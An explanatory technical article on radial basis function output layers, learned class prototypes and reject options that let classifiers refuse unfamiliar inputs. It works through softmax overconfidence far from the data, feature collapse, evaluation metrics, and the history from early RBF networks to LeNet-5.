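# Radial basis function output layers and learned class prototypes for rejecting unfamiliar inputs

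## How a classifier can refuse an input by measuring distance

A classifier with a radial basis function (RBF) output layer scores an input by its distance to one stored point per class, called the prototype. An RBF is any function whose value depends only on the distance to a fixed point. If an input is far from every prototype, the classifier can report that none of its classes fits. A classifier with the usual output layer, the softmax, cannot do this because it always divides a total probability of 1 among the known classes.

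Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, trace the use of distance layers in deep networks to LeNet-5, a 1998 network for reading handwritten characters. The softmax then became the standard choice, but van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, revived the distance layer in a method they named deterministic uncertainty quantification, or DUQ. A classifier's reject option is the rule by which it declines to name a class, so that a person or a fallback system can handle the case when a guess would be unsafe. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, point to two papers on such rules from 1970, well before deep learning.

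### Why a softmax always names a class

A neural classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which is usually much larger, turns an image or other input into a vector of features, and the output layer turns that vector into one score per class. In most networks the output layer is linear. It has a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for each class k, and the score is zₖ = wₖ·f + bₖ, where f is the feature vector and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Training adjusts both parts together until the correct class tends to get the highest score.

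The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. With three classes,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same shares, because lowering every score by ten multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. If uniformly low scores indicated that no class fits, the division would remove that information. Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, uses the term "closed-world assumption" for the requirement that the shares add up to one. There is no "none of the above" option, so a very strange input can still get a very high share for some class.

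One can still set a threshold on the largest share and refuse whatever falls below it. With three classes the largest share can sink no lower than one third, which happens when the classes tie. Nothing in ordinary training pushes unfamiliar inputs towards a tie, however. As van Amersfoort and colleagues point out, the only way to get one is to train on additional examples and hope that the effect carries over to whatever turns up later, and in practice it does not. (In many common networks the largest share even tends towards one as an input moves away from the training data.)

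### Prototypes, kernel values and a threshold

A distance layer keeps the feature extractor and replaces the linear scores. Let cₖ be the prototype of class k and d the ordinary straight-line distance from the feature vector f to cₖ. The RBF kernel value of the class is

Kₖ = exp(−d² / 2σ²).

The radial basis function kernel equals 1 when the input's features match the prototype exactly and falls towards 0 as they move away. The length scale σ sets how fast it falls. The value is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. DUQ uses this kernel with some additions, including a weight matrix for each class.

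The classifier picks the class with the largest kernel value if that value is at least a rejection threshold θ, and otherwise answers "unknown". *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on open-set recognition (classifying known classes while rejecting classes absent from training), gives this rule for any confidence score. For an RBF kernel, solving Kₖ ≥ θ for the distance gives d ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/θ)), so with θ = 0.5 the classifier accepts only inputs within 1.18σ of a prototype. The accepted region around each prototype is a circle when there are two features and a sphere when there are more.

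Measuring distance is not enough by itself, because a softmax placed on top of the distances brings the old problem back. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, a 2017 paper on learning classes from a handful of examples, contains the short derivation. The negative squared distance expands to

−‖f − cₖ‖² = −f·f + 2cₖ·f − cₖ·cₖ,

and the term f·f is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. What remains is a linear layer with weights 2cₖ and constant −cₖ·cₖ. The softmax depends only on how much nearer one prototype is than another. To refuse an input for being far from all of them, the classifier has to use the kernel values before any division.

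### A worked example

Suppose a feature extractor produces two features and the classifier has three classes, with prototypes at (0, 0) for cats, (4, 0) for trucks and (0, 4) for airplanes. The length scale is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The extractor maps an ordinary photograph of a cat to (0.3, 0.4). Its squared distance to the cat prototype is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so its kernel value is exp(−0.125) = 0.882. This is above the threshold, so the classifier accepts the photograph as a cat. The table adds three harder inputs. For comparison, its fourth column gives the largest softmax share, which here is the largest kernel value divided by the sum of all three.

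| Input | Features | Kernel values: cat, truck, airplane | Largest softmax share | Decision by kernel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.882, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.997 (cat) | cat |
| Cat sitting on a truck | (2, 0) | 0.135, 0.135, 0.000 | 0.500 (tie) | refuse |
| Chest X-ray | (−3, −3) | 0.0001, 0.000, 0.000 | 1.000 (cat) | refuse |
| Dog | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.975, 0.000, 0.001 | 0.999 (cat) | cat |

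The two scores differ most on the X-ray. It lies more than four length scales from the nearest prototype, yet its softmax share for "cat" is within a hundred-millionth of one, because the other two prototypes are even farther away. Habib Zadeh and colleagues showed the same contrast with trained networks on a toy problem of three classes in the plane. They refused every point whose largest softmax share was under 0.9. The refused points lay only where the softmax was split between classes, while wide regions without any data kept high confidence. With an RBF layer added, the same small network refused the empty regions as well.

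The length scale σ strongly affects which inputs the classifier rejects. If σ were 2 and nothing else changed, the cat on the truck would score 0.61, and the classifier would accept it as a cat or a truck, depending on the tie-break. If σ were 0.4, the ordinary cat's score would drop to 0.46 and the classifier would reject it. Once the prototypes and features are fixed, raising σ has the same effect as lowering θ, since both widen the circles within which the classifier accepts inputs. During training the effects differ, because σ also changes how strongly each example influences the network's updates.

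### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

The classifier refuses the picture of the cat on the truck because two known classes fit it, which makes it ambiguous, and refuses the X-ray because no known class fits it, which makes it unfamiliar. Hendrickx and colleagues call these two kinds of refusal ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection, while much of the literature uses the terms aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) defines the two so that adding similar examples to the training set reduces unfamiliarity but not ambiguity, since several labels really are possible for an ambiguous input. A system that has to choose which inputs to pay someone to label should therefore choose the unfamiliar ones.

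A softmax share of 0.5 is a fair signal of ambiguity, but the largest kernel value is low for both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues criticize DUQ for this, because the kernel decays so fast that a point between two prototypes scores much like a point far from all of them. In the example, one can still distinguish the two cases by looking at all three values, since the cat on the truck scores 0.135 for two classes. That gets harder as the length scale shrinks. At σ = 0.5 the picture scores only 0.0003 for each of its two classes, and anyone who sees only the largest value would think the picture was unfamiliar.

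Van Amersfoort and colleagues partly answer this in the DUQ paper. If two classes often overlap in the training data, the network can learn to place their prototypes close together and map ambiguous inputs between them, where both kernel values are fairly high. They showed this with two overlapping clouds of points, but they acknowledge that DUQ has no formal way to distinguish uncertainty caused by ambiguity between classes from uncertainty caused by unfamiliar inputs. This may not matter much if the classifier only has to decide whether to hand over a case, though the person who receives it would probably like to know the reason.

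### When an unfamiliar input lands on a prototype

The dog in the table is a worse problem. It belongs to none of the three classes, but the feature extractor places it closer to the cat prototype than the real cat, so its kernel value is higher (0.975 against 0.882). No threshold can reject the dog and accept the cat. Changing the length scale does not help, because the dog is nearer at any setting. The distance layer measures correctly, but the feature extractor has already discarded the information that distinguishes this dog from a cat.

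This is feature collapse, the mapping of different inputs to nearly the same features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, with the same classes used above. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, reaching 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features covered almost the same region as the cats', and a score based on Mahalanobis distance did hardly better than chance at telling dogs from the familiar images. Mahalanobis distance accounts for how the features vary and correlate, so the failure was not caused by a crude measure of distance.

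This happens because training rewards only features that help separate the training classes. To separate cats from trucks and airplanes, a network needs something like fur or ears, which dogs also have. Features that distinguish dogs from cats don't help with this task, so the extractor can discard them. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give a simpler example with two input numbers, where only the sign of the first determines the label. The best classifier ignores the second number, so an input of (1, 1000) looks ordinary even though nothing in the training data was close to it. Such an input should be flagged if the second number is an abnormal medical reading, but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet.

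Collapse can happen even between inputs that don't resemble each other the way cats and dogs do. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues trained a network on two clouds of points in the plane, then passed an unrelated grid of points through it. The network mapped the plane onto a single line, and a point far from both clouds landed on top of one of them. DUQ tries to prevent this with a training penalty that keeps the output responsive to changes in the input.

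### Measuring how well refusal works

With a higher threshold, the classifier rejects more unfamiliar inputs but also more familiar ones, so an error count at one threshold is not very informative. Researchers mostly report two numbers instead.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher confidence score than a random unfamiliar one. It doesn't depend on a particular threshold. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the AUROC for the dogs was 0.537. The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, often written FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs the classifier accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so a lower value is better.

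In an example with twenty familiar inputs and five unfamiliar ones, sixteen of the familiar inputs score above 0.9, and the other four score 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The unfamiliar inputs score 0.85, 0.65, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05, which puts them below 16, 18, 19, 20 and 20 familiar inputs respectively. The familiar input therefore scores higher in 93 of the 100 possible pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input, so the AUROC is 0.93. Accepting 95% of the familiar inputs, or nineteen of the twenty, requires lowering the threshold to 0.6. Two of the five unfamiliar inputs are then accepted too, so the false-positive rate is 40%.

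A refusal rule can therefore accept many unfamiliar inputs even when its AUROC looks excellent. This happens with real networks too. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) scored images by their largest softmax share. On one pair of image sets the AUROC was 95.3%, but the classifier still accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar images at the threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar ones. Papers differ over which inputs they label "positive". *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, labels unfamiliar inputs positive but still sets its threshold where 95% of the familiar data pass, so it is worth checking which mistake a reported false-positive rate counts.

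Larger networks have lowered the rate, but it remains high. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models, again using the largest softmax share, and treated the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection as familiar. Averaged over three sets of unfamiliar images, 66.5% got through at the 95% setting. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from outside those classes, the rate ranged from 83% for ResNet-18 to 56% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a far larger model pretrained on internet-scale data.

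## Why softmax confidence grows far from the data and radial basis outputs stay low

Far enough from the training data, a standard softmax classifier becomes almost certain of its answer. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for ReLU networks, the most common family of neural networks. They also proved that classical radial basis function (RBF) networks assign nearly equal probability to every class far from the data. The proofs don't cover two cases that matter for rejecting inputs: RBF layers that measure distances between learned features, as in DUQ, and ordinary photographs, whose pixel values are bounded.

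### Rays and regions

Each hidden unit of a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then applies a simple function to the result. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For any given input, some units are on (their result is positive) and the rest are off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is an affine function of the input x, with the form Vx + a, where the matrix V and the vector a depend on which units are on.

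A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, and the network computes a single affine function in each. The regions have flat sides and are convex, so a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it.

Multiplying an input x by a growing number t traces a ray of points tx from the origin. Because the regions are convex, the ray cannot return to a region it has left, and because there are finitely many regions, it eventually enters one and stays there (Lemma 3.1 of Hein and colleagues). For example, a network with one input and hidden units max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 3 − x) has three regions, with borders at 1 and 3, and a ray to the right stays in the last region once it passes 3. In a ray's final region, the network's output is t·Vx + a, with V and a fixed.

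### Softmax confidence along a ray

In that last region the score of class k is t(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is row k of V. The gap between the scores of two classes therefore grows linearly with t. Since the softmax depends only on these gaps, the probability of the class with the largest vₖ·x tends to 1 as t grows.

Suppose vₖ·x is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes, and the constants are zero. When the input is scaled by t, the largest share is 0.415 at t = 1, 0.936 at t = 10 and 0.9999 at t = 30. Scaling the input turns a small lead for the first class into near-certainty.

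Theorem 3.1 states this for almost every x, excluding only directions where two classes tie exactly. The theorem requires that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. If the two leading classes had identical rows, their scores would differ by a constant all along the ray, and neither class's softmax share would approach 1. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway.

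A threshold on the softmax share does not help, because the share eventually exceeds any threshold below 1 along the ray. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant before the softmax, does not help either. With a constant of 10, the gaps between scores reach the same size ten times as far along the ray.

Hein and colleagues measured the smallest factor by which they had to multiply images of random noise before a trained network gave some class 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They then trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise, including noise adjusted to raise the confidence. This raised the median for CIFAR-10 to 45.3 but left the median for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, at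 9.9. Such training can increase the factor needed, but the theorem still applies to the resulting network.

The whole input need not grow. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, extended the theorem to inputs of which only some entries are scaled. Their networks predict the stage of the disease from a brain scan and a date, so the scan stays within its usual range while the date moves on. The proof treats the fixed entries as part of the constants in the first layer, which leaves a smaller ReLU network whose entire input is scaled. (The condition on identical rows then has to hold for this smaller network. A classifier that ignores the date does not become more confident as the years pass.)

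### Networks with other components

Many current networks, transformers in particular, use smoother functions than the ReLU, and the theorem does not automatically extend to them. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, tested one of these functions, the GELU, which is nearly linear for large positive sums and nearly zero for large negative ones. They trained small networks to reproduce the curve x² between −3 and 3, then evaluated them far outside that range. In 14 of 15 networks, the output grew without bound on both sides instead of flattening on one. Because these networks fitted a curve rather than classifying inputs, the result shows that outputs can keep growing with a GELU but does not establish that classifiers in use behave this way.

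Transformers also contain layer norms, which shift and rescale a vector of activations to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single layer norm anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every input, however far it is from the training data. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs of unlimited size. The result applies to infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent on squared error. It depends on that training, because no single bound holds for all the weight settings that fit the training data equally well.

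For classifiers, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) draw a simpler conclusion in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*: scores after a layer norm stay bounded, so no class's softmax probability can tend to 1. Batch norm does not bound the scores because it rescales by statistics of the training set. Bounded scores can still produce very confident answers. With two classes, a score gap of 10 gives the leading class a probability of 0.99995.

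### Classical radial basis function networks

The second theorem concerns a network that places a kernel on every training input xₗ. The score of class k is

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²),

where the weights αₖₗ come from training and γ sets how fast the kernels fall. (In terms of the length scale, γ = 1/2σ².) A softmax turns the scores into shares. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input, n the number of classes, and α the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Theorem 3.2 states that if

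r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(α / log(1 + nε)),

then every class gets a share within ε of 1/n.

With ten classes, ε = 0.01, α = 10 and γ = 1, the inner logarithm is log(1.1) = 0.0953. Dividing 10 by this gives 104.9, so the radius is √log(104.9), or about 2.16. Any input farther than this from every training input, which is about three length scales, therefore gets a share between 0.09 and 0.11 for each class. The radius depends only weakly on the weights. Raising α to 1,000 increases it to 3.04.

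At distance r or more, no kernel exceeds exp(−γr²), so the scores of two classes differ by at most α·exp(−γr²). The condition on r makes this at most log(1 + nε), so the softmax probabilities are nearly equal. Since the RBF network also uses a softmax, the softmax does not by itself cause the high confidence of ReLU networks. Their scores grow with distance, while the scores of an RBF network shrink to zero.

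A softmax over kernel values can give high confidence only if the weights are large. With ten classes, one kernel per class and all weights equal to 1, an input exactly on a prototype gives that prototype's class a probability of only e/(e + 9) = 0.23. Comparing the kernel values directly with a threshold avoids this problem.

### An RBF layer on learned features

DUQ and similar methods place the kernels in feature space, where Theorem 3.2 does not rule out feature collapse. But Lemma 3.1 gives a weaker result for a ReLU feature extractor.

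Beyond some t the features of tx are t·Vx + a. Let Wₖ be the weight matrix that the layer applies for class k before measuring the distance to the prototype cₖ. (In a layer without such matrices, Wₖ changes nothing and one can leave it out.) The distance is then

d = ‖t·WₖVx + (Wₖa − cₖ)‖.

If WₖVx is not zero, d grows in proportion to t, and the kernel value exp(−d²/2σ²) falls rapidly toward zero. If WₖVx is zero, the class's linear map cancels the direction of the ray, so the distance stays at ‖Wₖa − cₖ‖ as t grows. The kernel value can then be any positive number up to 1, and it equals 1 if Wₖa = cₖ.

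Exact cancellation affects almost no directions unless the product WₖV is zero throughout a region. This can happen if the extractor ends with ReLU units and all of them are off in an unbounded region, because every input there then has all-zero features. In the example with cats, trucks and airplanes, the cat prototype was at (0, 0), so the classifier would accept every input in that region as a cat.

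*PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting how single cells respond to interventions, restates a closely related theorem for the Natural Posterior Network, a classifier that estimates the density of features. In its version, the density tends to zero along almost every ray if the rows of V are linearly independent. For an RBF layer, the derivation above needs only the weaker condition that WₖVx is not zero.

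Even where the kernel value must eventually vanish, it may still be high at a given distance. Take an extractor that keeps the first of two input numbers and drops the second, as in van Amersfoort and colleagues' example of an input at (1, 1000). If a prototype lies at 1, this input has a kernel value of 1. Ten times farther along the same ray, at (10, 10000), the feature is 10 and the kernel value is practically zero. The guarantee holds along this ray but doesn't help reject the first input.

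A layer norm at the end of the extractor removes the guarantee. As t grows, the rescaled features approach a fixed point that depends only on the direction of Vx, so the kernel value approaches a constant, which may be high or low. The layer norm therefore stops both the softmax scores and the distances from growing.

### A softmax over squared distances

Some prototype layers don't keep confidence low far from the data as kernels do. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* shows that a softmax over negative squared distances is a linear classifier on the features, because the squared norm of the features is the same for every class and cancels. Theorem 3.1 therefore applies to it if the features come from a ReLU network.

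With a single feature and prototypes at 0 and 10, an input at −1000 has squared distances of 1,000,000 and 1,020,100. The difference is 20,100, so the softmax gives the second class a probability of about exp(−20,100), which has more than 8,700 zeros after the decimal point, and the first class a probability of almost 1. For an input exactly on the first prototype, the difference is only 100, so the softmax confidence is lower there than at −1000.

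With a length scale of 1, both kernel values at −1000 are zero to thousands of decimal places, so the unnormalized distances correctly show that the input is unfamiliar.

The exponential removes the warning, and some other ways of normalizing distances do less harm. If each class's share were proportional to one over its squared distance, the two shares at −1000 would be 0.505 and 0.495. The harmonic loss, which *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) extends to other distance measures, normalizes in this general way. But an input at 5, halfway between the prototypes, would also split the shares evenly, so the shares alone still don't distinguish a distant input from an ambiguous one.

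### Images at a finite distance

Pixel values lie between fixed limits, usually 0 and 1 after rescaling, so an image can move only a limited distance along a ray. Hein and colleagues state that their first theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason. Within those limits, the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 network in its top class was 95% on test images, 80% on images of house numbers and 83% on noise. When they searched near each noise image for a version that the network classified more confidently, the average rose to 100%. Noise images that produce near-certainty are therefore easy to find by searching, but less common otherwise.

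Confidence may even fall on unfamiliar images that nobody has deliberately searched for, the reverse of what the ray argument suggests. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets with increasingly unusual inputs. The predictions tended to drift towards a constant, often close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data. The paper traced this drift to the later layers, where the features of unusual inputs had smaller norms than those of familiar ones, so the network's constant terms determined the output. Adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network, were an exception.

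Rocha and colleagues consider the two results compatible because they describe different conditions. Scores grow when nothing in the network limits them, whereas normalization layers and high-dimensional inputs make the drift to a constant more likely.

The drift may not help an RBF layer reject unfamiliar images. Along a ray, features move outwards and away from every prototype. If the features of unfamiliar images shrink instead, the kernel value falls only if the prototypes are far from the point towards which the features shrink. Features that shrink towards the origin would move closer to a prototype near it, like the one for cats in the example. Kang and colleagues studied networks with ordinary output layers, and training with an RBF layer might arrange the features differently. Neither theorem establishes how well an RBF layer rejects real images, so this has to be tested experimentally.

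### Treating the last layer as uncertain

Another remedy keeps the linear output layer but accounts for uncertainty in its weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the trained weight vector with a Gaussian distribution around it and average the predictions over that distribution. They get the distribution without retraining, from a Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature of the training loss. The more steeply the loss rises as a weight changes, the more certain that weight is.

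For two classes, let μ be the mean weight vector, Σ its covariance matrix and f the feature vector. The averaged score is approximately

z = μ·f / √(1 + (π/8) fᵀΣf),

and the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−|z|)). Without the denominator this is the ordinary classifier. Along a ray the features grow in proportion to t, but now the numerator and the denominator both do, so z settles at a finite value. The sign of z never changes, so neither does the predicted class.

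Theorem 2.4 of that paper shows that the limit of the confidence far from the data is at most the value given by |z| = ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain. If ‖μ‖ and λ are both 1, the bound is 0.83. If λ is 100, it is 0.54, close to the desired even split. But if λ is 0.01, the bound is 0.9999999, which barely restricts the confidence. The theorem guarantees a limit below 1, but whether that limit is low enough to be useful depends on the covariance. Widening the Gaussian lowers the bound, but it also lowers the confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width by aiming for high confidence on held-out familiar images and low confidence on noise.

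The proof covers only two classes. Experiments with more classes used noise images scaled by 2,000. On CIFAR-10 the average confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4%. On MNIST it stayed at 99.9%, and lowering it to 55.6% took a Gaussian over the weights of all layers. The gain was small for ordinary unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, the AUROC rose from 0.958 to 0.964.

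In the Alzheimer's application, Hoffmann and Klein trained on data from 2005 to 2008 and tested on scans from 2016 to 2025. The Bayesian last layer substantially improved these long-range predictions, where the scans' distance in time from the training data is the distance the theory describes.

Multiplying the weights into a hidden ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, showed that a standard way of setting the width of the Gaussian prior from the training data gives different answers for such equivalent networks. In the simplest case, the function c·max(0, ax), their formula can give a prior precision of 0.41 when a = c = 1 but 0.11, and so a wider Gaussian, when a = 3 and c = 1/3. They propose converting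 every network to a standard form before setting the width.

A related problem affects methods that draw several sets of weights and measure how much the resulting predictions disagree. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, this disagreement levels off as one entry of the input grows. It may level off at a low value, so moving an input farther from the data does not always increase the disagreement that would mark it as unfamiliar.

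The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes a more basic limit: a Bayesian last layer ignores uncertainty about the features themselves. The layer therefore cannot undo feature collapse.

### Adding a class for everything else

Rashid and colleagues add an output for "none of the known classes" and design its score to be the highest far from the data. The known classes keep their linear scores wₖ·f + bₖ. The extra class gets the score w·f² + b, where f² squares each feature separately and all entries of w must be positive. As the features grow, the squared term eventually exceeds any linear one.

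They prove that, for any feature extractor, the share of a known class cannot tend to 1 as an input is scaled up. For a ReLU extractor, under a condition like the one in Theorem 3.1, they also prove that the extra class's share tends to 1 along almost every ray. This is stronger than the Bayesian result, which allows a high limit, but again the theorem gives no distance at which it takes effect. If a known class has the score 5g for a feature of size g and the extra class has 0.01g², the extra class scores higher only when g exceeds 500.

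Rashid and colleagues' method is closer to measuring distances than it looks. Suppose a softmax over negative squared distances has a constant C added to its denominator. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by exp(f·f) gives back the linear scores for the known classes and turns the constant into an extra class with the score f·f + log C. This is the extra class in their method with every weight set to 1. The constant keeps the squared length f·f from cancelling, and LeNet-5's training loss contains a constant for much the same purpose.

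Their extra class is also trained on 300,000 assorted images that stand in for unfamiliar inputs. The table gives their false-positive rates at 95% acceptance for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The extreme inputs are noise images multiplied by 10,000. The last column averages the rates over six sets of unfamiliar images within the normal range, two of which are noise.

| Method | Learns from outlier images | Extreme inputs | Images in the normal range |
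|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | no | 100% | 51.1% |
| Softmax trained towards even shares on outliers | yes | 100% | 11.7% |
| Extra class with a linear score | yes | 20% | 5.7% |
| Extra class with a squared score | yes | 0% | 6.0% |
| Gaussian densities fitted to the features | no | 0% | 38.0% |

The squared score accounts for the improvement on extreme inputs. With a linear score, the rate was 20% with an error of 20 points over five runs, which is consistent with one run failing completely. On images in the normal range, the linear and squared scores perform equally well, so the improvement there comes from the outlier images.

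The last row shows the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, which is the closest in the table to an RBF layer because a Gaussian density also falls with distance from a class mean. It rejects every extreme input without training on outliers, but it accepts 38% of the unfamiliar images in the normal range. The comparison is not quite even, since Rashid and colleagues had the advantage of training on outliers. Still, it shows that a perfect result far from the data is little evidence of how well a method handles the unfamiliar images that a classifier is likely to receive.

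## From radial basis function networks to the output layer of LeNet-5

The classical RBF network began as a way to draw a smooth surface through measured points. Broomhead and Lowe (1988), in *Radial Basis Functions, Multi-Variable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, started from the problem of finding a function that takes given values f₁, …, fₘ at given points x₁, …, xₘ. They placed one radial basis function on each point and took their weighted sum, as in the network of Hein and colleagues' second theorem. Requiring the sum to equal fᵢ at every xᵢ gives m linear equations for the m weights. For many radial basis functions, these equations have exactly one solution if the points are all distinct.

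An exact fit also reproduces the noise in the data and needs one center for every data point. Broomhead and Lowe therefore used fewer centers than data points, added a constant term, and chose the weights that minimize the squared error. Since the output is linear in the weights, one matrix computation finds the best ones, whereas ordinary network training adjusts the weights in small steps and can settle on a worse solution. The computed weights are guaranteed to be the best only for the centers and radial basis function chosen beforehand.

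One of their examples was the exclusive-or problem, where the output should be 1 at the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0) of a square and 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1). No linear score can do this, but two kernels exp(−d²) centered on (0, 0) and (1, 1) can. The kernel values add up to 1.135 at each center and 0.736 at the other two corners, so the output 2.84 − 2.50 × (sum of kernels) is 0 at the centers and 1 at the other corners. Far from the square, both kernels are close to 0 and the output is close to the constant term, 2.84. An RBF network's output therefore levels off far from the data, but not necessarily at a value that signals rejection.

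Lowe (2015) recalls in *Radial Basis Function Networks* that the network was slow to catch on, though the original article had more than 3,000 citations by 2015.

### Clustering to find the centers

Broomhead and Lowe left open how to choose the centers. Moody and Darken (1989), in *Fast Learning in Networks of Locally-Tuned Processing Units*, considered training everything on labeled examples but chose a hybrid method that needed less computation. Platt, who proposed a closely related network, describes the hybrid's steps. First, the k-means algorithm finds the centers. It assigns each training input to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its inputs, and repeats until nothing changes. The distance from each center to its nearest neighbor then determines the width of its kernel. Finally, gradient descent on the squared error fits the output weights.

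Suppose the training inputs are 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 14, and there are two centers. The algorithm puts them at 2 and 11. The centers are 9 apart, so we give each kernel a length scale of 9. The last step then uses the labels to find one weight per kernel.

Training is fast partly because only a few kernels respond noticeably to any one input. The networks matched ordinary networks trained by back-propagation at predicting a chaotic time series and telling vowels apart, and they took much less time to train.

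Wettschereck and Dietterich noted another attraction, that one can interpret the centers as "prototypes". Unlike DUQ's prototypes, these come from clustering that ignores the labels, so one center may represent inputs from several classes. The widths also suit smooth interpolation better than rejection. In the example, a kernel threshold of 0.5 accepts any input within 1.18 × 9 = 10.6 of a center, which includes the whole gap between the two clusters.

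A larger problem is that the kernels compare raw inputs, so shifting a digit by a few pixels can move it far from every stored center even though it is still the same digit. "Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition", the paper that introduced LeNet-5, reports results for an RBF network with 100 kernels for each of the ten digits, clustered separately within each digit. This network misclassified 3.6% of the MNIST test digits, compared with 0.95% for LeNet-5. LeNet-5 also uses distances, but it computes them on learned features instead of raw inputs.

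### Rejection by lack of data

In *Local Learning Algorithms*, Bottou and Vapnik (1992) grouped RBF networks with nearest-neighbor methods as local methods, whose answer at a point depends mainly on the training examples near it. Such a classifier can reject an input that has no training examples nearby. Habib Zadeh and colleagues credit Bottou and Vapnik with calling this "rejection by lack of data", which corresponds to novelty rejection.

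Bottou and Vapnik's method retrained a small linear classifier on the neighbors of each test input. They reported that it improved both the error rate and the rejection performance on a character recognition task. When LeNet-5's designers later put this method on top of LeNet-4, a slightly smaller network, it improved rejection but not the error rate.

They measured the share of test digits the system had to reject to bring its error rate down to 0.5%. The rejection score was the gap between the two best classes, and every test image was a digit. Their comparison therefore tested rejection of ambiguous digits, not rejection by lack of data.

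### Character bitmaps as prototypes

LeNet-5 reads an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Its last hidden layer produces 84 features, and its output layer computes one squared distance per class,

dₖ = ‖f − cₖ‖²,

where cₖ is a stored code vector. The class with the smallest distance wins. There is no exponential and no length scale, so the output is a penalty that grows as the fit gets worse.

The designers drew the codes by hand. Each is a stylized picture of its character on a grid of 7 by 12 pixels, hence the 84 features, with every entry either +1 or −1. Two codes that differ in h pixels are a squared distance of 4h apart, because each differing entry contributes 2². Characters that look alike, such as capital O, small o and zero, have similar codes and so get similar penalties on an ambiguous image. A language model applied to the whole string can then resolve the ambiguity. This resemblance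 has little use for isolated digits, but the designers wanted the network to read the full set of printable characters.

They had two other reasons for using such codes. First, with one output unit per class, nearly every unit has to be off nearly all the time. They considered this hard to achieve with the squashing units of the time when there were more than a few dozen classes. Second, they needed to reject images that were not characters. To read a handwritten amount on a check, the system cut the string in more places than necessary and scored the pieces, many of which were half a digit or two digits joined together. The designers expected such pieces to fall outside the limited region around each code.

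The choice of ±1 also helped training. Each feature passes through the function 1.7159·tanh(2a/3), which levels off at ±1.7159. Training signals scale with the slope of this function, which is 0.76 where the output is 1 but only 0.02 where it is 1.7. If the codes had used values near the limits, the units would have saturated, with slopes close to zero, and learning would have become very slow.

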